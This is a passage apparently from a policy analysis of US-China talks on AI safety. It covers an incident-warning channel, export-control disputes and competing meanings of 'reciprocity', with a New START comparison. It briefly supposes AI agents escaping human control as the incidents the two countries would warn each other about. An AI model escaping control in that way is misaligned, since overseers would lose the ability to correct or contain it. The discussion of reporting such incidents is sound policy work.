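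Beijing has complained about export controls for years, but it has not publicly made the AI talks depend on them. In Geneva the complaint dominated the talks. In September 2026 China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel although Greer had kept chips off the agenda. In November Xi called for more communication on AI safety three days after the new rules came out. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep warnings separate from trade disputes, though China has so far given up nothing by agreeing, because the channel was still under development in mid-November. Bessent said in September that the two countries had extended their trade truce by two months from 10 November, so a harder test may come early in 2027, when the truce runs out in January unless they renew it.

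### Disagreements about facts and about the word "reciprocity"

Many of these disputes are about facts, and evidence could narrow them. One is whether China's leaders take the loss of control over AI seriously. Sheehan told the Los Angeles Times that American specialists struggle to believe that China is not pursuing human-level AI, and wonder whether its talk of practical applications hides a secret programme. Xi's recent statements about human control suggest that he takes the danger more seriously than his delegation did in Geneva, but he can make such statements without acting on them. A rule from Beijing requiring its laboratories to report escaped agents would be much better evidence.

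How much a shared method would help a rival is also a factual question, and CAISI could partly answer it by testing Chinese open-weight models. The value of the American lead is harder to establish because it depends on what the most advanced systems will be able to do. McGuire and Sheehan could agree on everything about today's models and still recommend different policies if only one of them expected a lead of a few months to be decisive.

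Other disputes would continue even if the parties agreed on all the facts, because they mean different things by reciprocity. American negotiators treat AI incidents as a separate subject, in which a country that receives a warning should give one in return and chips are irrelevant. Chinese officials apply the word to the whole relationship, including how Washington treats Chinese companies. Sheehan, like MacCarthy and Schonander, expects each country to do most safety work in its own interest, without needing reciprocity.

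Suppose China warns the United States about an escaped agent, and the next day Washington tightens its chip rules again. The American negotiators would say that they owe China a warning the next time they have one. A Chinese official could say that Washington had already responded to the favour by harming China. Neither side could prove its view with test results or incident logs.

The United States and China could still run the channel if they agreed in writing to warn each other regardless of disputes over chips, tariffs or Taiwan. The United States and Russia kept such a promise in a worse dispute. After their data exchange under New START collapsed, both said they would continue to announce missile launches.
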